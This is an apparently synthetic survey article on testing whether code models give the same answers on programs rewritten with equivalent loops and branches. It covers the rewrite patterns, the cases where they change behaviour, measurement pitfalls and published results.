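# Rewriting Loops and Branches to Test Whether Code Models Depend on Surface Syntax

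## What an invariance test of a code model is

An invariance test of a code model, a learned model that takes source code as input, compares the model's answer on a program with its answer on a rewritten version that behaves the same way. For example, a programmer can repeat an action with a for loop or a while loop, and can choose between two values with an if-else block or a one-line conditional expression. The computer produces the same results either way, but the code model receives a different input. If the model's answers differ, the cause is either the way the code is written or chance.

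The comparison matters because people use code models to find bugs, duplicated code and security holes. Changing the kind of loop around a security hole does not remove it, so a detector that finds the hole in only one version is unreliable, and an ordinary accuracy score may not show this.

### One function written four ways

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, illustrate their edits on a short Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list. With a for loop it looks like this, apart from a few changed names:

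```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

The else block does nothing useful, but it gives the later edits something to work on. With a while loop, the function has to keep track of its own position in the list:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
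        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    return total
```

A branch swap negates the condition and exchanges the two blocks. Inside the original for loop, the result is:

```python
        if not n % 2 == 0:
            total += 0
        else:
            total += n
```

And a conditional expression, or ternary, squeezes the whole choice into one line:

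```python
        total += n if n % 2 == 0 else 0
```

All four functions return 6 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The other three differ from the original by control-flow rewrites, which change how loops or branches are written but not what the program does. A rewrite is behaviour-preserving if the new program gives the same results and visible effects as the original on every input. A variant is the program that such a rewrite produces.

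"Every input" is a demanding standard, and the while version meets it only if `nums` is a list or something else with a length and numbered positions. Researchers usually check a finite number of inputs instead. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska adopt a formal definition that requires only that the variant pass the original's test suite.

### The relation between the two answers

Let p be a program, T a behaviour-preserving rewrite and M a model. The test checks whether

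M(T(p)) = M(p).

*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) applies this relation to models that suggest names for Java methods. Checking the relation doesn't require knowing the right answer, so researchers can use it on unlabelled code. However, a model that answers "yes" to every question satisfies it perfectly. Invariance is useful only in a model that is also accurate, so a test needs to report both.

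Strict equality suits tasks with a short, definite answer, such as labelling what a function does, labelling whether it contains a defect, or predicting what `sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns. The relation also applies to questions about pairs of programs. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) test detectors that judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. They rewrite only one member of each pair, so the requirement becomes M(p, T(q)) = M(p, q).

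Method names are a borderline case. Rabin and colleagues count `result_compute` as an exact match for `computeResult` because both contain the same words, ignoring case and order, but they would still count a reasonable synonym as a different answer.

When a model generates code, an invariance test should check whether the verdict on the output stays the same, even if the text changes. Researchers usually obtain this verdict by running tests on the output. For example, a model translating `sum_even` into Java might return a for loop when given the for version and a while loop when given the while version, and both translations would be correct. Other kinds of output need different checks. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), models write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program guarantees, and a verifier checks them. The paper reports flip rates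 between 27.2% and 39.2% for three language models on 1,794 rewritten programs. Here, a flip means that the model produced a verifiable specification for the original program but not for the variant.

For some tasks, such as authorship attribution, in which a model guesses who wrote a piece of code, invariance is not obviously the right requirement. A habit of writing while loops is evidence about the author, so a model that changes its guess when those loops are rewritten may be working correctly.

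### Why loop and branch edits differ from renaming

Renaming variables is the most common edit in this field, but a model can pass a renaming test and fail a loop test, or the reverse, because the two edits change the abstract syntax tree differently. A parser builds this tree of statements and expressions from source code, with names at the leaves. Rabin and colleagues point out that renaming changes the values at the leaves but not the tree's shape, while replacing one kind of loop with another removes nodes and inserts new ones.

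In the syntax tree of `sum_even`, the for loop is a single node with the variable `n`, the list `nums` and the loop body beneath it. The while version replaces that node with a different kind, which has a comparison beneath it, and adds three assignments elsewhere. The branch swap changes the tree less, inserting a `not` and swapping two subtrees. The ternary removes the if statement and merges two assignments into one. None of these rewrites renames `total`.

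A model that guessed the function's purpose from the words `total` and `sum_even` would probably pass all three edits, even if it didn't track what the loop does. Renaming would reveal its reliance on those words. A model that relied on the typical shape of a summing loop would be stable under renaming but not under the three edits. In Python, the two kinds of change overlap somewhat, because the while version adds a new name, `i`, and a call to `len`. A Java loop that already counts with an index can change form without adding any names.

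### Loop exchange and loop interchange

Replacing a for loop with a while loop, or the reverse, is called loop exchange. Loop interchange is a different edit that swaps the order of two nested loops, so a program that went through a table row by row now goes column by column. Compilers do this for speed, because memory works faster when a program visits neighbouring cells in turn. *Enhancing the Power of Polyhedral-Based Optimizations with Coordinate-Based Hill Climbing* (2026) states that, for the swap to be safe, the new order must respect the dependencies between iterations. Adding up a table of integers gives the same total in either order. But if each cell takes its value from the cell diagonally above it to the right, the swap breaks the program, because going column by column reaches a cell before the one it depends on.

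Loop interchange also appears in research that uses language models to optimize code. The dataset *Step-TP* (2026) lists it, as "loop reorder", among the steps for speeding up numerical programs. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model proposes interchanges and a compiler carries them out. In this research the model chooses the edit, and nobody compares its answers before and after.

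Loop interchange is almost never used as an invariance test. Xu and colleagues assembled 51 rewriting operators, eight of which act on loops, but none of the eight swaps nested loops. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models judge whether two programs are equivalent, does include the edit. Some of its pairs are programs for graphics processors, which a compiler generated by applying different optimisation schedules to the same computation. Those schedules can include loop reordering, but also tiling, fusion and unrolling, so no score in the benchmark measures the effect of interchange alone. Equivalence for these pairs also disregards rounding errors. No published test appears to isolate loop interchange, and most of the evidence on "loops" in this field concerns loop exchange.

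### The kinds of model

Researchers have run these tests on very different systems, and an edit to the tree reaches each of them by a different route.

- Tree-path networks, such as code2vec and code2seq, break the syntax tree into paths that run from one leaf to another and combine those paths into a summary of the program.
- Graph networks, such as the gated graph neural network (GGNN), add links to the tree that show, for instance, where a value comes from, and pass information between neighbouring nodes for a fixed number of steps.
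- Pretrained transformers, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, learn from large collections of code by filling in hidden or following words, after which researchers train them further on one task.
- Prompted language models, such as the GPT series, receive the task as a written instruction and need no further training for it.
- Agents are language models that work in a loop with tools, so that they can open files, edit them and run tests before they answer.

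In the running example, the path from `total` to `nums` passes through a for node in the original and a while node in the variant, so code2vec treats them as different paths. A prompted model receives a somewhat different and longer text. An agent may be able to run both versions and inspect the results, so its answer is a poor guide to what the underlying model would output without running the code.

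### Measures

The basic measure is the prediction change rate: the share of variants on which the model's answer differs from its answer on the original. It treats all changes alike, whether they do harm or not. Rabin and colleagues therefore split the outcomes into five transitions between correct and wrong answers. With invented numbers for 100 variants, each from a different program, the split might look like this:

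| Answer on the original | Answer on the variant | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 60 |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 16 |
| Wrong | Correct | 4 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 10 |

The prediction change rate is 24%, from the three rows in which the answer changed. The accuracy drop is 6 percentage points, from 70% on the originals to 64% on the variants. Ten of the 70 originally correct answers become wrong, a correct-to-wrong rate of about 14%. Because one experiment can produce all three figures, "24%" in one paper and "6 points" in another may describe equally stable models.

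Rabin and colleagues found no clear correspondence between the prediction change rate and the drop in conventional accuracy scores. In all three networks they tested, predictions changed more often when the original prediction was wrong. A high change rate can therefore come largely from a model switching between wrong answers.

How often a model changes its answer also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that guesses at random changes its answer half the time on a yes-or-no question and about 97% of the time when there are 38 labels, so comparing change rates across tasks is risky.

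Researchers also have to decide how much of each program to rewrite. An eligible site is a place where a given rewrite can be safely applied. For a method with three eligible loops, one-site rewriting produces three variants with one altered loop each, while all-site rewriting produces a single variant with all three altered. One-site rewriting keeps each edit small but gives long programs more weight. For example, 90 short programs with one loop each and 10 long programs with nine loops each yield 180 one-site variants, half of them from the long programs. If the model's answer changes on every variant of the long programs and on no others, the change rate is 50% of variants but only 10% of programs.

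### How a count can mislead

Some programs contain no code that a given edit can change. Suppose an edit rewrites for loops, and 400 of the 1,000 programs in a benchmark contain one. If a model gives a different answer on 80 of the 400 variants, the change rate is 20% among the programs the edit applies to. The rate falls to 8% if the researcher counts the other 600 programs as unchanged.

The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the model answers 800 of the 1,000 originals correctly, including 320 of the 400 with a for loop, and loop exchange has no effect on it. If the researcher divides the 320 correct answers on variants by the full 1,000, accuracy seems to fall from 80% to 32%, but only because the 600 programs that have no variant are counted as wrong.

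The remedy is to compare the same programs before and after each edit. Xu and colleagues report results both for the full test set, including untouched pairs, and for the affected pairs alone. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report the share of distinct benchmark programs that a model gets right after each kind of edit, but they don't give the number of eligible programs alongside it, which makes their accuracy drops hard to interpret.

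Giving a model more tries raises its score. If a model has a 60% chance of answering any version of a program correctly, it scores 60% on both the original and a single variant. With two variants per program, and credit for success on either, its score on variants rises to 84%, because the chance of failing twice is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The rewrite then seems to help by 24 points. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska create up to two variants per program for each edit, and their per-program rates appear to give credit when either one succeeds. They also allow most of their models up to five attempts at each question, telling the model after each failure that its answer was incorrect. This should not favour either originals or variants, since it applies to both, but it means the scores measure performance with repeated feedback rather than the accuracy of first answers.

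Answers can also change at random. A trained code2vec network gives the same label each time it receives the same input, but a prompted language model often does not. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every program, independently on each run, and exchanging loops has no effect on it. Out of 100 programs, we expect it to answer 64 correctly both times and 4 incorrectly both times, while 16 go from correct to wrong and 16 from wrong to correct. The rewrite seems to have broken a fifth of the originally correct answers and made 16 more programs solvable, but all of these changes are random. Accuracy stays at 80% because the changes in each direction cancel out, so the accuracy drop is the safer measure here. To interpret the transitions, a researcher needs to run the model on the unedited program a second time and count how many answers change.

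The edits also add randomness when a program picks at random which sites to edit. Xu and colleagues therefore generate the variants several times with different random seeds. This accounts for the choice of edits, but would not by itself measure how much a model's answers vary on identical input.

### From metamorphic testing to code models

The idea behind the relation is older than code models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) applied it to ordinary software. Testing normally assumes an oracle, meaning some way of knowing the right output, but often there is none. If a program reports the shortest route between two points in a large network, checking that no shorter one exists may be as hard as the original problem. They proposed building a new input from an old one so that the two outputs must stand in a known relation. For example, in a network without one-way links,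 swapping the start and the destination should leave the shortest distance unchanged. They added that the path itself may differ, because there can be several shortest paths, and tests of generated code have to make the same allowance.

For code models, the new input is a program rewritten without changing its behaviour. Wang and Christodorescu (2019), in *COSET*, built an early benchmark of this sort from 84,165 programs, each labelled with the strategy it uses, such as bubble sort or merge sort. They applied eight behaviour-preserving edits and recorded the share of predictions that changed. Loop unrolling, which writes out some of a loop's repetitions in full, changed between 14.6% and 27.7% of the answers from three networks that took source code as input, and 5.3% of the answers from a fourth model that took records of the program's execution. One would expect this difference if the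 first three depended on how the code was written, but the four models also differed in other ways. Two months later, Wang and Su (2019), in *Learning Blended, Precise Semantic Program Embeddings*, used the same edits to measure how often models changed their predictions.

Loop exchange appeared in August 2019 in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, by Rabin, Wang and Alipour. In one example from an online demonstration, code2vec was given a Java method that checks whether a number is prime. It named the method "isPrime" when the code used a for loop but "skip" when it used a while loop, and "isPrime" was not among its top five suggestions for the second version. The paper required the model to "behave similarly" on both versions and considered setting a threshold, but did not settle how close the two answers had to be. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving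 Transformations* (2020) required that outputs not differ substantially. Later in 2020, Rabin and colleagues required them to be exactly equal.

The most systematic count of what followed is by Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*. They reviewed 45 studies published between 2019 and September 2024, which went by many names, including adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation. In these studies they found 121 distinct edits:

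| Kind of edit | Distinct edits | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 15 | 86.5% |
| Inserting dead code | 27 | 64.5% |
| Control flow | 19 | 58% |

The control-flow figure overstates how much is known about loops and branches, because the category also includes edits such as wrapping a statement in `if(true)` or reordering independent statements. Asgari and colleagues cite about fifteen studies that used loop exchange, but only two each for the ternary edit and the branch swap.

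The studies also favor a few older models. CodeBERT appears in 15 of the 45 studies and code2vec in 10, compared with 5 for GPT-type models. The most common tasks are clone detection and method naming, at 29% of studies each. Code completion accounts for 9%, translation for 6.5% and repair for 4.5%, so most of the work in the review concerns small models that return a label rather than models that write code.

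## Loop and branch rewrites, and when they preserve behaviour

Each control-flow rewrite follows a short pattern that preserves behaviour in most programs but changes the result in some. These exceptions matter because a model that changes its answer may be right to do so if the rewrite changed what the program does.

In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 28 publications that rewrite code this way. The table shows how many used each loop or branch rewrite. Most of the patterns follow Xu and colleagues. In the patterns, I is the code that sets up a loop, U is the update after each pass, P and Q are conditions, and A and B are blocks of code.

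| Rewrite | Before | After | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| For to while | `for (I; P; U) B` | `I; while (P) { B U; }` | 9 |
| While to for | `while (P) B` | `for (; P; ) B` | 9 |
| Switch to if | `switch (x) { case 1: A; break; case 2: B }` | `if (x == 1) A else if (x == 2) B` | 6 |
| Splitting a condition | `if (P && Q) B` | `if (P) { if (Q) B }` | 4 |
| Branch swap | `if (P) A else B` | `if (!P) B else A` | 3 |
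| Ternary to if-else | `x = P ? a : b;` | `if (P) x = a; else x = b;` | 3 |
| If-else to ternary | `if (P) x = a; else x = b;` | `x = P ? a : b;` | 1 |
| Unrolling a while loop | `while (P) B` | `while (P) { B while (P) B break; }` | 1 |

By comparison, 25 of the 28 rename variables.

### For loops and while loops

In Java, C and C++, the header of a for loop holds the setup, the condition and the update. To make a while loop, the rewrite moves the setup in front of the loop and the update to the end of the body. This goes wrong if the body contains a `continue`, which skips the rest of the current pass. Take this loop, with `s` starting at 0:

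```c
for (i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    s += i;
}
```

It adds 0, 1, 3 and 4, so `s` ends at 8. The naive while version looks equivalent:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    s += i;
    i++;
}
```

The first two passes add 0 and 1. When `i` reaches 2, the `continue` jumps back to the test without running `i++`. So `i` stays at 2, the test stays true, and the program never ends.

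In the Java specification, Oracle's *Chapter 14. Blocks, Statements, and Patterns* states that a `continue` in a for loop runs the update before the next pass, whereas in a while loop it goes straight back to the condition. *8 Statements*, from the C++20 standard, defines the for loop as a while loop inside a block, except for the same `continue` rule and a rule about which names may clash.

A tool can repair the variant by copying the update before the `continue`, as in `if (i == 2) { i++; continue; }`, which gives 8 again. But the tool must work out which loop each `continue` belongs to, and in Java a labelled `continue` inside a nested loop can refer to the outer one. Skipping loops that contain `continue` is simpler. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) convert a for loop only if its body contains no `continue`. Xu and colleagues leave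 out any loop whose jumps their tool cannot handle.

Variable scope causes another problem. The `i` in `for (int i = 0; ...)` exists only inside the loop. Once the declaration moves in front of the loop, `i` exists until the end of the surrounding block, so a method with two such loops declares `i` twice and fails to compile. To prevent this, He and colleagues wrap the declaration and the new loop together in braces.

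Rewriting a `while` loop as a `for` loop preserves behaviour if the setup and update slots stay empty, because `for (; P; ) B` does the same thing as `while (P) B`. The result looks odd, since few programmers write loops that way. A more natural version would move `i = 0` and `i++` into the header, but then a `continue` that used to skip `i++` now runs it.

The example for this rewrite in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) contains a mistake. The for loop starts at 1 but the while loop starts at 0, so the while loop makes ten passes instead of nine. This is probably a misprint rather than a fault in the tool.

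Java also has a for loop that goes through a collection without a counter. Oracle defines it by translating it into an ordinary for loop, and a rewriting tool can use the same translation. The translation evaluates the collection expression once, before the first pass. A while loop that calls `getItems().size()` on every pass could behave differently if `getItems()` returns something new each time.

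### Do-while loops

A do-while loop tests its condition after the body, so the body always runs at least once, whereas a while loop's body may not run at all. If a tool turns `while (P) B` into `do B while (P);`, the variant runs the body once even when `P` is false from the start, so a loop over an empty list may try to read an item that isn't there. Xu and colleagues avoid this by adding a guard: `if (P) { do B while (P); }`.

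In the other direction, their pattern is `while (true) { B if (!P) break; }`. The test now sits at the end of the body, where a `continue` can skip it. Take this loop, with `i` and `s` both starting at 0:

```c
do {
    i++;
    if (i == 3) continue;
    s += i;
} while (i < 3);
```

In a do-while loop, `continue` jumps to the test, so this loop adds 1 and 2, skips 3 and stops with `s` at 3. If a tool applied the pattern without checking for `continue`, the jump would skip the test too, and the loop would make one more pass, add 4 and stop with `s` at 7. This mistake is harder to notice than an endless loop because the program ends normally and gives a plausible result.

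### Loops in Python

A Python for loop fetches items from an object until none are left. The while version of `sum_even` in the previous section steps through numbered positions, so it fails on a generator, which produces items one at a time and has no length. With a dictionary, it can return the wrong result without raising an error, because a dictionary has a length and accepts square brackets, but the brackets look up a key, not a position. Given `{0: 5, 1: 6}`, the for version goes through the keys 0 and 1 and returns 0, but the while version looks up the values 5 and 6 and returns 6.

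Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, avoid the problem by writing out the steps that a for loop performs implicitly. Applied to `sum_even`, their rewrite would look roughly like this:

```python
    items = iter(nums)
    while True:
        try:
            n = next(items)
        except StopIteration:
            break
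        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
```

This rewrite works on anything a for loop accepts. A `continue` doesn't change the behaviour, because each pass begins by fetching the next item. The drawback is that people rarely write loops like this by hand, so the variant is unusual as well as different from the original. He et al. leave out Python loops.

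Mahmud and colleagues don't apply this rewrite if `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration` has another meaning in the module, for example because the module defines its own function called `next`. They also exclude asynchronous loops, which fetch items differently. A loop such as `for x in 1, 2:` needs extra parentheses in the rewrite, because `iter(1, 2)` would treat the 1 as a function to call.

Python allows an `else` block after a loop, which runs only if the loop ends without a `break`. This includes `while` loops, so a `while` version that counts positions can keep the block as it is. The version above always ends with a `break`, so its `else` block would never run. Mahmud and colleagues use a flag to record whether one of the original `break` statements ended the loop.

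Some programs change a list while looping over it. With `nums = [2, 4, 6]`, the loop `for n in nums: nums.remove(n)` removes the 2, then moves to the second position, which now holds the 6. It removes the 6 and stops, leaving `[4]`. A while loop that checks `len(nums)` on every pass does the same. But if the rewrite stores the length in advance, the loop tries to read a third item from a list that has only one left, and the program crashes. Assigning a new list to `nums` inside the loop also makes the two versions differ, because the for loop continues with the old list and the while loop switches to the new one.

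The loop variable can also end up with a different value. After `for i in range(5)`, `i` is 4. The usual while version adds 1 at the end of each pass and leaves `i` at 5, so later code that uses `i` gets a different number. If the body changes `i`, the for loop overwrites the change on the next pass, but the while loop continues from the new value. C and Java don't have this problem with counting loops, because their for loops update the counter the same way the while version does.

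### Swapping the branches

A tool that swaps the two blocks of an if-else must also negate the condition. The safest way is to put the whole condition in parentheses and write `!` or `not` in front. Without the parentheses, the negation may cover only part of the condition. In C, `!n % 2 == 0` means `(!n) % 2 == 0`, which is true for every integer except 0. Python applies `not` after comparisons, so `not n % 2 == 0` is correct, but `not a or b` means `(not a) or b`.

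It is tempting to flip the operator instead, replacing `x < 1` with `x >= 1`. This works for integers but not for floating-point numbers, which include NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as 0.0/0.0. Comparing NaN with anything using `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` gives false. Suppose `x` is NaN:

```java
if (x < 1) a(); else b();       // original: calls b
if (x >= 1) b(); else a();      // flipped operator: calls a
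if (!(x < 1)) b(); else a();    // negated condition: calls b
```

Chains of conditions need braces when their branches are swapped. Without them, swapping the branches of `if (p) b(); else if (q) a();` gives `if (!p) if (q) a(); else b();`. Java and C attach an `else` to the nearest `if`, so the `else` now belongs to `if (q)`. When `p` is true, the original calls `b` and the variant does nothing. When `p` and `q` are both false, the original does nothing and the variant calls `b`. Mahmud et al. skip an `if` whose else branch is another `if`, while He et al. swap each `if` in the chain separately. He et al. also rewrite an `if` that has no `else`, by leaving the first block empty and moving the code into a new `else` block.

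### If-else and ternary

A ternary can replace an if-else when the two branches differ only in a value, for example when both assign to the same variable. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* gives a looser rule, `condition ? StatementA : StatementB`. Java does not accept a ternary as a statement, so a tool that followed this rule literally would produce code that does not compile.

In Java, even the assignment form can change the result:

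```java
Object o;
if (true) o = 1; else o = 2.0;    // o holds the integer 1
o = true ? 1 : 2.0;               // o holds 1.0
```

A ternary has a single type, so if its two values have different numeric types, Java usually converts the chosen value to a common type, here a floating-point number, before storing it. The Java specification calls this binary numeric promotion. The blog of jOOQ, a Java database library, gives a similar example, in which a program prints 1.0 although the ternary selects an Integer object. The documentation of Error Prone, Google's bug checker, warns about the same behaviour.

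The conversion can also crash the program. An if-else can return null when the string `s` is null, and otherwise the number written in `s`. But DZone's *javas ternary is tricky with autoboxingunboxing* explains that a ternary ending in `(Long) null : Long.parseLong(s)` has the primitive type `long`, which cannot be null. When `s` is null, converting the null to a `long` throws an exception.

OpenJDK's bug tracker entry *JDK 6888770* quotes a further rule. If a ternary pairs a Character object with a constant integer that fits in a `char`, the ternary has the type `char`. So if `letter` is a Character, `false ? letter : 98` gives "b", whose character code is 98.

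A tool can avoid all three problems by requiring both values to have the same type. The reverse edit needs the same check, because turning `o = true ? 1 : 2.0` into an if-else changes the value of `o` from 1.0 to 1. Python does not convert the values, so the ternary version of `sum_even` is safe.

Replacing an `if`/`else` with a ternary can also change behaviour, because Java works out which array element an assignment refers to before it evaluates the right-hand side. If `k` is 1, the statement `if (k > 1) a[k++] = x; else a[k++] = y;` stores `y`. The ternary version, `a[k++] = k > 1 ? x : y;`, raises `k` to 2 before testing it and stores `x`.

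### Switch statements and compound conditions

In a traditional Java switch statement, as Oracle explains, execution continues into the next case unless something such as a `break` stops it. Take this switch, with `score` starting at 0:

```java
switch (level) {
    case 1: score += 10;
    case 2: score += 5;
}
```

When `level` is 1, both additions run and `score` ends at 15, but a simple if-else chain would leave it at 10. A tool therefore has to either check that every case ends with a `break` or a similar jump, or copy the later cases into the earlier branches.

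A rewrite from `switch` to an if-else chain also has to remove the `break` statements, because a leftover `break` would end any loop that contains the switch. It should store the tested value in a variable first, since `switch (next())` calls `next` once and a chain of comparisons might call it several times. In Java 19, a switch on a null string throws an exception, whereas a chain of tests such as `"a".equals(s)` moves on to the final else.

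The reverse edit, from `if` to `switch`, works only when every test compares the same value with a different constant. Java 19 also does not allow a `switch` on a `long` or a floating-point number.

Splitting `if (P && Q) B` into two nested ifs is safe if there is no else. If there is an else block E, the tool has to copy it to both levels, as Mahmud and colleagues do, because an E attached only to the inner if would not run when P is false. The tests must also stay in the same order. In `if (list != null && list.size() > 0)`, testing the size first would crash on a null list. Merging two nested ifs is safe if neither has an else and the outer block contains nothing but the inner if.

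For "or", Xu and colleagues turn `if (P || Q) B` into `if (P) B else if (Q) B`. The `else` is necessary because two separate ifs would run B twice when both conditions are true.

### Loop unrolling

Mahmud and colleagues unroll a while loop by adding a copy of the whole loop to the end of its body, followed by a `break`. The program evaluates the condition as many times as before, which matters if evaluating it has side effects. They exclude loops with an else block, because the added `break` would prevent that block from running.

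Orvalho and Kwiatkowska unroll from the other end, stopping the loop one or two passes early and writing the remaining passes after it. Their example starts from the while version of `sum_even`. After the shortened loop, a final block handles the last item if `len(nums) > i`. Like the loop, this block checks whether the number `n` is even, but as printed it adds `n` in both branches. The else branch should add 0, as it does in the original. For `[1, 2, 3]`, the original returns 2 and the variant's total is 5. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, both totals are 6 because the final number is even. The variant would therefore satisfy the paper's definition of a behaviour-preserving edit if every list in the test suite ended with an even number.

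This may be a misprint in the listing, and the program that produced the test variants may not make the same mistake. The program is still worth checking because unrolling caused the largest accuracy drops in that study.

Unrolling from the end also requires that the loop have no early exits. If a `break` ends the loop early, the unrolled code after the loop must not run, but the test `len(nums) > i` would still let it run.

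### Why no tool can check every rewrite

No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. Suppose one could, and we wanted to know whether some program R ever finishes on a certain input. We could write one program that runs R on that input and then returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when R finishes, so we could use the tool to decide whether any given program finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

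Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auto-SPT* that a perfect detector of equivalent programs is therefore impossible.

The theorem also limits invariance. Kincaid and Zhu (2026) note in *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* that no program analysis can give equivalent results for all equivalent programs. Strictly, an analysis that gives every program the same result would do this, but it would be useless. Kincaid and Zhu instead prove that some conventional analyses respond predictably to specific changes, such as renaming and loop unrolling. The theorem does not strictly apply to a model that accepts only programs up to a fixed length, because a table could in principle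 list the right answer for each one, though nobody could build that table in practice.

A particular rewrite can still be safe. For example, we can show that `while (P) B` and `for (; P; ) B` are equivalent from the definitions of the two loops, without analysing P or B. But no general check can catch every mistake after a rewrite has been applied.

### How researchers check their variants

Researchers combine several partial checks. Before an edit, a tool can test whether the edit's conditions hold, for instance by checking whether the loop contains a `continue`. After the edit, it can parse and compile the new program, then run both versions on the same inputs.

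Xu and colleagues applied their 51 operators together to three collections of programs: Java methods from BigCloneBench, and solutions to programming problems from Google Code Jam and OJClone. Where they could, they then compared the exit status, the printed output and any files the programs wrote.

| Collection | Programs changed | Variants compiled | Programs run and compared | Inputs | Differences |
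|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | 5,742 of 5,864 | – | – | – | – |
| Google Code Jam | 756 of 758 | 557 of 557 | 383 | 1,821 | 0 |
| OJClone | 5,363 of 5,691 | 2,655 of 2,655 | 782 | 3,461 | 0 |

This is good evidence for the programs Xu and colleagues ran. If more than about one variant in 400 had been broken in a way that these inputs reveal, 1,165 comparisons would probably have shown at least one difference. But each program ran on fewer than five inputs on average, so errors that appear only on unusual inputs could remain. They also kept only inputs on which the original program ended normally and gave stable results, and 392 of the 1,557 programs they selected dropped out before the comparison. They could parse the BigCloneBench variants but not run them, because those methods come without the surrounding code they need.

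Mahmud and colleagues rewrite whole repositories to test coding agents, so one variant can contain thousands of edits. If one edit in 1,000 goes wrong, a variant with 3,000 edits has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. They therefore skip any edit they cannot show to be safe.

The researchers checked their 14 rewrites on three Python projects: SymPy (12,994 tests), sqlfluff (10,060) and xarray (19,917). They applied each rewrite separately, everywhere it fitted, so any failure could have been traced to the rewrite that caused it. Every test gave the same outcome as before under all 14 rewrites. Before giving a variant to an agent, they also ran the tests for that agent's task. They acknowledge that code the tests never reach remains unchecked.

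Hooda and colleagues rely on tests much more heavily. They had a language model generate 20 new rewrites and the programs that apply them, then ran unit tests on 1,000 rewritten programs. Depending on the rewrite, between 11 and 840 programs changed and still passed. The method produces unusual edits easily, but nobody has stated the conditions under which those edits preserve behaviour. If the unit tests miss a bug in a variant, the variant counts as correct.

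### Reusing published rewrites

Many studies take their rewrites from earlier work. One common source is a set for C and C++ that Quiring and colleagues published in 2019, in research on disguising who wrote a program. Another is SPAT, a Java tool by Yu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2022. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) adapted ten rewrites from Quiring and colleagues and applied nine from SPAT. In 2026, He and colleagues reused SPAT's Java code, including its check for `continue`. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* collected 18 rewrites from several papers, including work by Rabin and colleagues.

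Reuse saves effort and makes studies easier to compare, but it can also spread mistakes. Hort and colleagues found this while trying to improve tools that detect security holes. They wanted to know whether the majority answer across rewritten versions of a function would be right more often than the detector's first answer, for example when it calls the original safe but five rewritten versions vulnerable.

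Hort and colleagues found 28 publications with 94 different rewrites between them. Nineteen of the publications had shared their code, and four of those 19 offered several rewrites for C or C++, the languages of the functions to be tested. These four provided 39 rewrites. Hort and colleagues applied each rewrite to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 functions from open-source projects, and inspected up to 20 results for each by hand. They rejected 23 of the 39 rewrites for changing what the code did.

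One of the faulty rewrites moved the declaration of a variable into a loop:

```c
// Before
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

// After
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

In the second version, `i` no longer exists when the second loop starts, so the code does not compile. Another tool, which renames variables, did not account for the assembly code in some Devign functions.

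Hort and colleagues rejected a rewrite if they found a single error, and they used the code on functions that its developers may never have tried, so the 23 rejections do not mean that most variants in published studies are wrong. A rewrite can be reliable on short contest solutions and fail on code from a large project, so researchers who reuse one on new programs need to check it again.

The 16 remaining rewrites did not help the detectors. Hort and colleagues tested two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, on 2,732 functions, and the detectors changed their answers on 49% of the variants. This is weak evidence about loops and branches because, by the paper's counts, only 821 of about 17,200 variants came from the two rewrites that changed loops or compound conditions. Most came from edits to spacing, comments, unused code and variable declarations. A 49% change rate on a yes-or-no question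 is also close to what random guessing would produce, so the variants may have caused some problem unrelated to how the detectors interpret code.

Combining the answers lowered accuracy:

| Method | VulBERTa | PLBART |
|---|---|---|
| Original function only | 64.71% | 61.79% |
| Majority vote with variants, ties counted as safe | 51.43% | 48.13% |
| Average of predicted probabilities, with variants | 52.49% | 50.84% |
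| Best weighted combination with variants | 52.34% | 59.19% |

Most of these combinations were less accurate than always answering "not vulnerable", which would be right about 54% of the time on the full collection. Combining both detectors with the variants reached 60.61% at best. Averaging the two detectors' answers on the original functions alone gave 62.52%, still below VulBERTa's own score.

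## Tests on models that label a single program

Some code models take one program and return a short label, such as a method name or a prediction of whether a function contains a security hole. Rabin and colleagues ran an early and unusually large test of these models. They applied six rewrites to Java methods and produced 2.8 million variants, 78,358 of them by loop exchange.

### Naming Java methods

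The models had to predict a method's name from its body. For a body that adds up the numbers in a list, `sum` would be a good answer. The task is easy to test on a large scale because programmers have already named every method.

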